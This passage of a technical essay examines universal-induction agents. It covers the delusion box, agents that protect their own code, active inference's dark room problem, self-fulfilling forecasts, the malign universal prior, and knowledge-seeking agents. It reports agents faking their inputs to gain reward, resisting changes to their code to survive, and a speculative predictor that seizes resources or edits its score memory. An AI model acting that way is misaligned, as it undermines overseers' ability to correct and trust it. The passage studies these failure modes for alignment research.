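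The goal-seeking agent is easier to tempt. Its goal is a condition on its observations, so the box can print observations that satisfy it. Suppose faking the goal takes three steps and achieving it takes ten. Each step of delay halves the value, so faking the goal is worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-3}$ and achieving it is worth at most $2^{-10}$. The agent prefers the fake whenever $P$ exceeds 1/128. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions can also depend on the agent's actions, so a designer could make every history in which the agent programs the box worthless, but the designer would have to know in advance which actions program it.

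The prediction-seeking agent can program the delusion box to print zeros forever and predict a zero each time, without understanding the world. The environments in the paper are deterministic programs, so each wrong forecast removes at least half of the remaining weight, and an environment with prior weight $w$ can cause at most about $-\log_2 w$ mistakes. Suppose the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$, and all the environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/8. By Ring and Orseau's reasoning, the agent might make 100 mistakes before it learned exactly how its world works, but only about three before it concluded that its world contains a box. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not, it starts the zeros, because any observation from outside could cause another mistake. This reasoning is loose, because a wrong forecast need not remove weight mainly from the environments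 without a box.

The bound on mistakes also limits how much a predictor can gain from the box. In a deterministic world, an honest predictor would make at most about 100 mistakes and then always be right, so the box can prevent only those mistakes. In a noisy world, the box would keep preventing mistakes forever. Someone who predicts fair coin tosses is wrong half the time, however long they watch, and the box would make them right every time.

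The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from zeros that it programmed itself. It may learn from them that it has a box, but after that it can compute every output in advance. While it uses the box, it misses observations of the outside world that could still rule out many hypotheses. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently, which does not exclude occasional use.

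Of the three agents that use the box, the reward-seeker has to falsify only one number and can still observe everything else. The prediction-seeker has to replace everything it sees with something it can predict, so it stops observing its environment.

### When the agent's own code can change

So far, nothing could harm an agent while it watched its zeros. In the second half of the paper, the agent's code sits inside the environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the code. The agent can now be harmed, because it may stop pursuing its utility if its code changes. Ring and Orseau add a survival agent for comparison, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

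To compare this agent with the reward-seeker, they consider a simple case. The code can only be the original or that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0. Whatever the box shows, the agent still receives information about its true reward. While the original code runs, the optimal reward-seeking agent uses the box to show itself a reward of 1. If the simpleton's code replaces it, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, so the reward-seeker has the same utility as the survival agent and makes the same choices.

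This result depends on what would replace the agent. If the replacement code also set the reward to 1, the reward-seeker would have no reason to resist the change, but the survival agent would still resist. Ring and Orseau still conclude more broadly that, "under reasonable circumstances", real reward-seeking agents with a delusion box can behave like survival agents. Such agents would value survival only as a means to reward.

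The survival agent may stop exploring. Suppose one of its actions deletes its code for one step and then restores it. After enough experience of this, the agent never takes that action again, so it never finds out whether the action later becomes harmless.

The optimal prediction-seeker protects its code to survive, much as the survival agent does, because in its case the simpleton lets the real world's observations through the box, which leads to many wrong predictions in a complicated world. A learning prediction-seeker faces a conflict, because it must look at the outside world to notice threats, but looking leads to mistakes that lower its score. Ring and Orseau suspect that it would still find the box quite appealing. The reward-seeker has no such conflict, because it can watch for danger while the box shows it a perfect reward.

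The knowledge-seeker must keep its code intact in order to learn, but survival alone teaches it nothing new, so its behaviour differs from the survival agent's.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because few are as rigorous as theorems and proofs. The formula for the reward-seeker's threshold comes from a short derivation. The claims about how a mortal prediction-seeker would behave are much less formal, and the paper doesn't include them among its statements.

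### The dark room

A similar problem has troubled neuroscientists. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by Karl Friston, explains the behaviour of organisms by their need to reduce surprise. The surprise of an observation $o$ is its log loss, $-\log p(o\mid m)$, under the organism's model $m$. Since this is often too hard to compute, the theory replaces it with free energy, which is never smaller:

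$$F=-\log p(o\mid m)+\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid o,m)\big)$$

Here $x$ stands for the hidden causes of the observation and $Q$ for the organism's current beliefs about them. The organism can reduce $F$ by improving those beliefs, which is perception, or by changing what it observes, which is action. The dark room problem is that such an organism could apparently minimize $F$ by finding a dark, silent room and never leaving.

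*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation debating this. Chris Thornton, who plays the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If an organism measures surprise by the frequencies of its raw sensory data, the dark room is its best choice. If it may instead interpret the data in any way, almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, and the theory becomes true by definition.

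Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match. All four minimise surprise and see a pink blob, but they assign probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. Another expects to see blobs and does nothing. A third treats untextured colour as improbable and wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises the blob as a pink elephant and flees.

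Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. In a dark room, the entropy of the sensory data, $H(s)$, is low, but the theory concerns average surprise given the organism's model, $H(s\mid m)$, which can be high if the organism expects something else. Cave animals live in the dark because they evolved to expect it. Other animals expect to be warm and fed. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of innate prior beliefs.

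Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.99 to being fed in any hour and 0.01 to being hungry. The animal is always hungry in the dark room but is fed 80 per cent of the time in the woods.

| Place | Entropy of what happens | Average surprise under the animal's model |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Woods | 0.72 bits | 1.34 bits |

Minimising surprise relative to this model leads an animal to the woods, whereas minimising entropy would keep it in the dark room. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the theory's main textbook, Lundh (2026) concludes that the dark room objection fails for this reason.

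### Are these expectations preferences?

The animal keeps trying to leave the dark room only because its expectation of food, unlike an ordinary belief, doesn't adjust to the evidence. An ordinary forecaster that spent a week there would learn to expect hunger. Solomonoff induction would learn this quickly, because a program that always predicts hunger is short, and from then on the room would no longer surprise it.

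The earlier formula for expected log loss includes the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_a\,\|\,q)$, which a forecaster lowers by correcting its forecast $q$. If $q$ is fixed, the agent can lower the divergence only by acting to make the world match $q$, so $q$ serves as a target.

The formal models keep this target separate from the agent's forecasts. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes it as a "biased" distribution that encodes the agent's goals. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) calls the corresponding term of the agent's objective "utility". *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses the theory to design experiments, writes the preferred distribution over outcomes as $p^*$ and notes that one can treat $\log p^*(y)$ as the reward for outcome $y$.

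The translation also works in reverse. Given any reward $r(y)$ over finitely many outcomes, one can set $p^*(y)$ proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The logarithm of $p^*$ then equals the reward minus a constant, so it ranks actions the same way. Users who want 1s and users who want 0s can therefore both express what they want as an expectation.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that active inference, unlike reinforcement learning, is meant to work without reward. But they add that researchers who test it on reinforcement learning tasks commonly use the environment's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. They also compared four agents that had to find their way through a small grid. The agents' preference distributions differed in how strongly they favored the goal and in whether they included intermediate goals. These differences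 affected both performance and learning. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), who defend the theory in *Controlled Optimism*, see no essential difference between desires and predictions. In their view, we make optimistic predictions, such as that our blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine, and then act to fulfil them. How firmly we hold a prediction determines whether it works more like a goal or a belief. A child's view of herself as a maths whiz works as a goal, but she may revise it like a belief if she discovers that she isn't very good at maths. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily outweigh the expectation of food.

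Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, object that calling a prediction optimistic presupposes a desire. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's is a feast with friends, because they want different things. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with a thermostat and a drip that supplies the right nutrients. The room would satisfy every bodily expectation, but most of us would leave.

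They also argue that we often try to prevent what we predict. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight might bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions moved us to fulfil them, this prediction should make the person drink more. A formal model can avoid the problem by keeping a forecast of heavy drinking separate from a target of moderate drinking. But that separation brings back the distinction between belief and desire that Van de Cruys and colleagues reject.

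Lundh defends the theory against the dark room objection but insists that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. Klein (2018) is more critical. In *What do predictive coders want?*, he argues that proposals to solve the problem with prediction alone either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation, and that the free energy principle might avoid both faults only by becoming an idealised model that is literally false.

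A fixed preference distribution counts as an objective here. For animals, we at least have a good account of its origin, since those that did not avoid starvation left few descendants. Van de Cruys and colleagues rely on such an account when they say that everything else follows once we specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations. The universal prior has no comparable history. It favours short programs, which gives "always fed" no advantage over "always hungry".

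### Curiosity in expected free energy

There is another proposed way out of the dark room. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent which minimises free energy over a long future will explore, because what it learns now helps it avoid errors later. To plan ahead, the agent minimises expected free energy, which for an action $a$ with possible outcomes $y$ is

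$$G(a)=-\mathbf{E}\big[\log p^*(y)\big]-\text{expected information gain}$$

The first term is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. The second term lowers $G$ further for actions the agent would learn from, so an agent with no preference between outcomes would seek only information.

The three levers from the earlier example show how the terms trade off. Lever L always shows 0, R shows the result of a fair coin toss, and N always shows the same unknown number. We can compare an agent that weakly prefers 0s with one that strongly prefers them.

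| Lever | $G$ if $p^*(0)=0.6$ | $G$ if $p^*(0)=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.74 bits | 0.15 bits |
| R | 1.03 bits | 1.74 bits |
| N | 0.03 bits | 0.74 bits |

With the weak preference, the agent pulls N to find out what it shows. With the strong one, it pulls L and gets a 0. Its choice changes at $p^*(0)=0.8$. Because both terms use the same units, the agent needs no separate setting for curiosity, but whoever chooses the preference distribution also decides how curious the agent is.

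Seth and colleagues say that the information term emerges from the mathematics and isn't an ad hoc addition. Millidge and colleagues, who co-wrote that reply, complicate this claim in their own paper. They construct what they consider the natural extension of free energy to the future, and show that it discourages exploration. Subtracting expected information gain from this quantity yields expected free energy. Whether minimising free energy over the future leads to exploration therefore depends on which version of the quantity a theorist chooses.

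The appeal to long-term error also has a gap, because learning about the world reduces later errors only for an agent that will have to deal with the world. An agent that expects nothing in particular and can stay in the dark room forever already has a long-term error of zero. If hunger would eventually make the room surprising, the expectation of food again drives the agent out. Sun and Firestone add that the theory doesn't specify how long the long term is. They also point to a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, despite having little time left to benefit from better predictions.

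### Forecasts that make themselves true

A passive predictor doesn't choose its outputs for their effects, but its forecasts can still have effects if people read them and respond.

*Predictors as Agents*, a post on machine learning, imagines two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who suspect each other of plotting. Bob checks an AI system's forecast of whether Alice will denounce him. Suppose that if the forecast is 90 per cent, Bob spreads rumours about her, which makes the probability that she denounces him exactly 90 per cent. If the forecast is 1 per cent, he makes peace, and the probability becomes 1 per cent. Either forecast is accurate once Bob has read it. A forecast that causes the probabilities it states is called a fixed point.

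Accuracy alone gives no reason to choose between these forecasts, but the 90 per cent forecast has an expected log loss of 0.47 bits and the 1 per cent forecast has one of 0.08. A prediction-seeking agent would therefore publish the second and prevent the quarrel, but only because peace happens to be more predictable. If the rumours made a denunciation 99.9 per cent certain, the same agent would start the quarrel.

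*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful system trained only to predict would choose the fixed point with the best score. Its author later added a correction rejecting this argument. Suppose the system publishes the 90 per cent forecast 70 per cent of the time and the 1 per cent forecast 30 per cent of the time. Ordinary training compares each forecast with what followed and adjusts it towards the outcome. After the 90 per cent forecasts, Alice denounces Bob nine times in ten, so the adjustments cancel out on average. They also cancel out for the 1 per cent forecasts. Training therefore leaves the 70/30 split roughly where it was, although the rarer forecast has the better score. According to the correction, the split may drift somewhat, probably towards the more common forecast, and simpler fixed points should gain weight, but neither effect amounts to steering the world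 towards predictable outcomes.

The result would be different if training gave the system credit for the effects of its forecasts. At a 70/30 split, the average loss is about 0.35 bits. A reinforcement learning method that used low loss as the reward would shift the system towards publishing the 1 per cent forecast, because doing so leads to better scores. A developer who tried many versions of the system on real users and kept those with the lowest loss would cause the same shift. The result depends on whether the method compares the scores that follow from different outputs or only corrects each output in light of what happened.

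The question also arises for language models, because they continue text that includes their own earlier output. Some researchers think of them as predictors of themselves. On this view, an action is a prediction that comes true because the system makes it, as when a robot predicts that it will pick up a glass and the prediction moves its arm. Such a system could act without a reward or utility function. If several predictions would each come true, the system's training and prompt determine which one it makes, much as the 70/30 split determined how often Bob saw each forecast.

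Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, suggests that a much more powerful predictor of this kind could, in theory, learn to take control of resources so that only easily predictable inputs reached it, or edit the memory that stores its score. Either scheme would amount to a delusion box made of ordinary hardware. However, Kiefer doubts that present AI systems have the motivation for such schemes, and argues that they lack the kind of drive found in living things.

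### Hypotheses with goals of their own

Even a passive predictor may contain something that seeks goals. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior itself may be malign. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and a few of those universes may contain intelligent beings. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere is making important decisions with the universal prior. They could then make the part of their world that the program prints match that person's data until a crucial moment, when they switch to a false continuation that serves their ends. Christiano suspected that such programs could carry much of the prior's weight, because the correct hypothesis has to specify both the laws of our universe and where in it the data come from, while the beings can search for data worth influencing. The main reply is that these programs lose weight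 whenever they predict falsely, so they can't keep deceiving the predictor. Dominance still bounds the mixture's total excess log loss. It is also far from clear that locating our data through another universe takes fewer bits than locating them directly. But the bound doesn't limit the harm from any single error, so a person who relies on the prediction for one irreversible decision could lose a great deal even while the total error stays within the bound.

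## Making knowledge the goal

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring showed that a prediction-seeking agent can improve its score by learning less. Orseau proposed an agent with the opposite aim, one that acts in order to learn. Universal induction alone doesn't ensure such learning, because Solomonoff's guarantee covers only the path the agent takes.

For AIXI the guarantee takes the following form. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ be the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\pi$ is AIXI's own policy, $\mu$ the true environment and $\xi$ the universal mixture, then over time

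$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}\to 0$$

AIXI learns how much reward its own way of acting will bring, which is called on-path convergence. But Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. Similarly, someone who has eaten at the same restaurant for years can predict the next meal there and still be wrong about the food at the restaurant next door.

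### Why AIXI stops exploring

Suppose AIXI knows that a left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right lever has never given a reward, but AIXI assigns probability $p$ to the hypothesis that it would give a reward of 1 on every pull from now on. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total.

Pulling left forever is worth 5. Pulling right once, then staying if it gives a reward and going back if it doesn't, is worth $10p+4.5(1-p)$. That exceeds 5 only if $p$ is above 1/11. Below this value AIXI pulls left, and since the left lever provides no evidence about the right one, $p$ does not change.

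A more generous prior would only postpone the last attempt. Suppose the right lever never gives any reward. If AIXI kept pulling it forever, on-path convergence would make its forecasts for those pulls accurate, and AIXI would stop because the pulls reduce its total reward. So it makes its last pull at some step $T$. Now take a second world that is identical through step $T$, but in which every later pull of the right lever gives a reward of 1. AIXI has the same history there, so it takes the same actions and never observes the difference. Both worlds are computable, so both are in the mixture.

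In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau proved that AIXI can be suboptimal and extended the result to any prior fixed in advance. He traced the problem to the agent being active, unlike a sequence predictor, which is passive.

### A prior that forbids departures

Dogmatic priors, which threaten AIXI with punishment for leaving a fixed routine, do much more damage. Leike and Hutter show how to build one for any computable policy, however foolish. They start with an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy. After the first departure it gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. Then they mix the two:

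$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

$\xi'$ still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as a universal mixture. But as long as the agent follows the policy, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift weight between them, and $\nu$, which carries the threat of hell, keeps $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the weight. Departing from the policy therefore has a value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

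With $\varepsilon=0.01$, AIXI is 99 per cent sure that departing from the policy leads to hell, and it will follow the policy as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then averages a reward of 1/3, which is less than random guessing would earn.

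The same change of prior would have little effect on a passive predictor. Since $\xi'$ is always at least $\varepsilon/2$ times $\xi$, its total log loss over an infinite future exceeds that of $\xi$ by at most $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits.

One can object that nobody would choose such a prior. In *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a forum discussion of the result, one participant grants only that a "ridiculous universal prior" would take ridiculously long to correct, and that there is a fuzzy domain of good ones. Leike and Hutter also call the machines behind their examples unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. We could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine each simulate the other with a short interpreter, but then we have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller looked for a stable probability distribution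 over machines that simulate one another and found that none exists.

They also show that if AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows exactly that policy. There is also a universal prior under which all policies are equally good. So the reward formula together with "some universal prior" doesn't determine a single action. One exception is an AIXI that looks only one step ahead, which does succeed at predicting bits because threats to its later rewards don't affect it. Another is Orseau's result, which doesn't depend on a strange prior.

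### An agent without a teacher

One could repair AIXI by making it explore more, but Orseau proposed removing the reward instead. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objects that AIXI can't be called fully autonomous because it needs a "teacher" whose rewards define its tasks. Orseau (2014), in the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, adds that one can see this as an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

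His replacement is "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". It acts and plans, as AIXI does, but its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives three ways to turn that goal into a utility function. In the table, $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the mixture gives to the observations in history $h$, given the agent's actions, and $\mathrm{Ent}(w)=-\sum_\nu w_\nu\log_2 w_\nu$ measures how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true.

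| Agent | Utility | What the agent seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Square | $-\xi(h)$ | Improbable histories |
| Shannon | $-\log_2\xi(h)$ | Improbable histories, measured in bits |
| KL | $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ before the observation minus $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ after it | Less uncertainty about the environment |

The Square agent is the knowledge-seeker that Ring and Orseau tested with the delusion box. The KL agent is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the earlier formula for expected information gain. A single surprising observation can leave the agent less certain, which counts as a loss, but the average gain over all possible observations is never negative.

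In a deterministic world, improbable observations are instructive because they rule out more hypotheses, but noise breaks this connection. For any action, the entropy of the result splits into two parts:

$$H(\xi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)+\sum_\nu w_\nu\,H(\nu)$$

The sum with the divergences is the expected information gain. The other sum is noise, the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The Shannon agent maximises the total, while the KL agent maximises only the information gain.

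### Ten pulls

The three levers from the earlier example show how much this makes them differ. Lever L always shows 0, R shows the result of a fair coin toss, and N always shows the same unknown number. We add a fourth lever, B, which tosses a biased coin. The agent knows that one side comes up three times in four, and considers the two sides equally likely to be that one.

| Lever | Shannon, one pull | Shannon, ten pulls | KL, one pull | KL, ten pulls |
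|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| R | 1 bit | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| N | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B | 1 bit | 8.95 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.84 bits |

The Shannon agent values R, N and B equally on the first pull. Over ten pulls, it values the fair coin ten times as much as the unknown number, N. The Square agent also prefers the coin over ten pulls, because any particular series of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1024, whereas each possible series from ten pulls of N has a probability of 1/2.

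With ten pulls, the KL agent pulls N once and B nine times, and expects to gain about 1.8 bits of information. Its use of B shows that it doesn't avoid noise as such. It accepts noisy results as long as they help it decide between hypotheses, and each toss becomes less valuable as the agent grows surer which way the coin is biased.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that his 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. He granted that one could well call this self-delusion.

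The same fault occurs in practical machine learning, where designers sometimes make an agent curious by rewarding it for errors in its own predictions. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm* (2024) describes an example from Deepak Pathak and colleagues, in which an agent watches leaves moving in the wind. It can never predict them exactly, so it may keep watching. Pathak's group trained the agent to work out which action it had taken between two successive observations, and to keep only the features that helped with this. The agent then ignores the leaves, because they move the same way whatever it does. This filter removes noise that is unrelated to the agent's actions, which isn't quite the distinction the KL agent makes. Lever R might pass the filter, since a 1 on the display is evidence that the agent didn't pull L.

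### What the KL agent learns

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) shows that the KL agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, doesn't treat noise as information, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

An informal argument suggests why the KL agent can learn what untaken actions would lead to, even though AIXI fails to do so with the same mixture. On-path convergence applies to the KL agent too, so the information it expects to gain from its own policy must eventually approach zero. Since it follows the most informative policy available, every other policy must then have almost nothing left to teach it either. The hypotheses that still carry weight must therefore nearly agree about what every other policy would lead to. AIXI can settle on a path where its hypotheses agree while they still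 disagree about other paths, whereas the KL agent seeks out the paths where they disagree.

These results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The definition works for any countable class of hypotheses and any prior over them. Orseau and colleagues focus on the class of all computable environments, including noisy ones, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. Even with the guarantee, an agent can permanently lose access to evidence. If it goes through one of two doors and the other locks for good, it may never learn what was behind the locked door.

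The known guarantees for the Shannon agent are narrower. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that in deterministic computable environments, the value of the Shannon agent's policy converges to the best possible value, as the KL agent's does. Orseau proved this in 2011 for a class of horizon functions, which determine how far ahead the agent looks.

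Knowledge-seeking and prediction-seeking differ most when the agent can enter a trap. Orseau imagines a trap in which every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent whose goal was to be able to predict all its possible futures could achieve it immediately by jumping in. A knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to jumping in, because it would learn nothing there.

A KL agent avoids traps only because they limit what it can learn, though. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to an empty cupboard or to a trap from which the agent can't return to its levers. Opening it reveals 1 bit. A KL agent with ten steps left would spend nine of them on levers N and B and open the door on the tenth, when being trapped would no longer reduce what it can learn.

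The missing probability in Solomonoff's mixture can also lead an agent to prefer an action that teaches it nothing. In an example by Leike and Hutter, an agent considers two hypotheses and cares only about the next observation. Action $\alpha$ has a 0.1 chance of producing an observation, which reveals the true hypothesis, and otherwise the environment's output stops. Action $\beta$ has a 0.5 chance of producing an observation, which is the same under both hypotheses. With the raw probabilities, the Shannon agent values $\alpha$ at 0.43 bits and $\beta$ at 0.5, so it prefers $\beta$.

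They fix this by rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. The values become 1 bit and 0 bits, so the agent takes $\alpha$. But it now ignores that $\alpha$ stops the output nine times in ten. If the missing probability stands for death, the agent accepts a 90 per cent risk of dying to tell two hypotheses apart.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested these agents in small simulated mazes. The standard maze was a 10-by-10 grid with one hidden dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent on it. The penalty was 1 for moving onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The agent saw only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. Nobody can run the full universal mixture, so the agents used much smaller sets of hypotheses. They planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures, and the experimenters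 averaged the results over 50 runs.

They used two models of the maze. In the simpler one, the agent knew the layout but not where the dispenser was, which gave it 100 hypotheses, one per tile. In the richer one, it was unsure about each tile separately, including whether it was a wall.

With the simple model, all uncertainty disappeared once an agent found the dispenser. The dispenser's irregular rewards were then the only unpredictable thing left in the maze, so the Shannon and Square agents stayed to watch them. The KL agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, which made it only marginally better at exploring. With the richer model, the KL agent explored far more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, had moved on by step 172, and had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited,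 because each visit refined its estimate of whether the tile ever gave a reward.

The experimenters also added a tile to trap entropy-seekers. It shows random symbols from an alphabet so large that any particular symbol is less probable than anything the agent expects to see elsewhere. The Shannon and Square agents got stuck on this tile and stopped exploring, but the KL agent explored normally.

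Aslanides also ran an approximation of AIXI in the standard maze. With either model, it effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps on average. In a larger maze, it settled for a poor dispenser without discovering a better one. With the simple model, it earned much less reward than the Shannon and Square agents, which ignore reward. Aslanides had no good explanation for AIXI's low score. The Shannon and Square agents seek entropy, so they had a reason to stand on the tile that dispensed reward, which was also the noisy one.

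These experiments illustrate the definitions more than they test the theorems. All the agents started with uniform priors over simple mazes and planned only six steps ahead. The Shannon agent was also handicapped because the planner needs an upper limit on utility. Its utility has none, since $-\log\xi$ grows without bound as the probability approaches zero, so the experimenters had to pick a limit arbitrarily.

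Leike and Hutter prove that, for Shannon and KL agents with a finite planning horizon, a policy within any chosen distance of the best is limit computable. This means a program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. To find an exactly optimal policy this way, the program might also need an oracle that reveals whether any given program halts. Near-optimal versions of AIXI are limit computable too, so by this measure the agents without reward are no harder to compute.

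### How autonomous is it?

In the MIRI interview, Orseau's main argument for his agent is that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent can't plant new knowledge for itself to find, because it already knows what it planted. He thinks knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

Orseau also argues that making knowledge the goal removes the dilemma that defeats AIXI. A reward-seeking agent must divide its time between collecting the rewards it knows about and looking for better ones, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent achieves its goal by exploring. He says this unifies epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) with instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals).

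The argument about faking is strong for the KL agent, but it didn't hold for the agent Orseau originally proposed, which a noise generator would satisfy indefinitely. The unification follows from the choice of goal, because an agent whose only goal is to find things out achieves it by finding things out. That gives an agent with another goal, or with none, no reason to adopt this one.

The claim of autonomy is correct in the sense that nobody has to hand out rewards or define a task in advance, because the agent computes its utility from its own hypotheses and weights. But a designer still has to write the utility function and set how far ahead the agent looks. The choice between Shannon and KL utility determines whether the agent explores a maze or watches a noisy tile.

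The KL agent's objective also depends on how its predictions are divided into hypotheses. Consider two KL agents facing lever N. The first has two equally weighted hypotheses, "stuck on 0" and "stuck on 1". The second has a single hypothesis, that a coin toss at the first pull decides the number, which the lever then repeats forever. Both agents give the same probability to every possible series of results, yet the first pull is worth 1 bit to the first agent and nothing to the second, which regards the result as noise. The universal mixture contains all three hypotheses, with weights that depend on the reference machine. The KL agent can ignore noise only because its objective depends on this division. The Shannon agent's objective depends only on its predictions, so a defender of pure induction who wants prediction alone to supply the goal is left with that agent, which can't ignore noise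 and would watch television static.

It is unclear how useful such an agent would be. In the maze, it walked past the dispenser because it placed no value on reward. In a hospital, a KL agent would have a reason to give a drug whose effects it didn't know, but not once it knew that the drug worked. The patients' recovery would matter to it only as data. It might learn more about medicine than any doctor and still have no reason to treat anyone. Instrumental convergence arguments suggest that it might also seek resources to learn with.

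### Exploring for the sake of reward

Knowledge-seeking can also help an agent whose goal is reward. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) alternates between seeking knowledge and seeking reward. It calculates the expected information gain of the best knowledge-seeking policy. If the gain is above a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows that policy for a while. Otherwise, it takes one step of AIXI's reward-seeking policy. After either, it recalculates. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

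An exploration phase lasts for one effective horizon, the number of steps after which all later rewards together make up no more than a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the total. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, the horizon is 459 steps. Aslanides and colleagues used the same discount factor in their mazes, but their planner searched only six steps ahead, far short of this horizon.

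BayesExp achieves what Orseau proved AIXI can't. In every computable environment, noisy ones included,

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(V^{*}_{k}-V^{\pi}_{k}\big)\to 0$$

where $V^{*}_{k}$ is the value of the best policy from step $k$ onwards and $V^{\pi}_{k}$ is the value of the agent's own. The average shortfall disappears, whatever the reference machine. This property is called weak asymptotic optimality. The agent seeks reward only when it has little left to learn, at which point its estimates are also reliable for policies it isn't following, and exploration takes up a vanishing share of its time.

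The proof works only if the discount makes the effective horizon grow more slowly than the agent's age. Discounting by a constant factor meets this condition, but some slower forms of discounting don't. Leike and Hutter expect that BayesExp isn't limit computable, but they construct a limit-computable approximation with the same guarantee. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) concerns a stronger standard, under which the shortfall itself must go to zero, not just its average.

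BayesExp also escapes the dogmatic prior. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that leaving its routine leads to hell would expect to gain about 0.08 bits of information by leaving, if one departure settled the matter. It leaves once the exploration threshold falls far enough. Leike and Hutter object that the agent must take actions that it knows will very likely be extremely harmful or dangerous. If hell turns out not to exist, the agent no longer has that reason to keep to its routine. If hell is real, the agent will never get another reward, but it can still satisfy weak asymptotic optimality, because $V^{*}_{k}$ is the best value still achievable from the agent's current position, and in hell every policy achieves that value.

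## Acting by continuing an observed pattern

AIXI, the prediction-seeking agent and the knowledge-seeking agents all act on a standard that a designer wrote down. An agent might not need such a standard if it could watch someone behave well and continue that behavior. Solomonoff induction is best at continuing sequences, so it could then supply the agent's actions as well as its beliefs.

### Precedent in place of a goal

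Akira Pyinya has proposed an agent of this kind in a series of online posts. In *A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI . 1*, Pyinya argues that past events and behaviour are our only evidence about human values, and that any goal or reward we program into a machine captures only a fraction of what made the behaviour right. An agent with Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI) therefore has no built-in goal. It follows the pattern of past behaviour that was right. Pyinya calls this behaviour the precedent, a term from common law, in which judges decide new cases by following earlier decisions.

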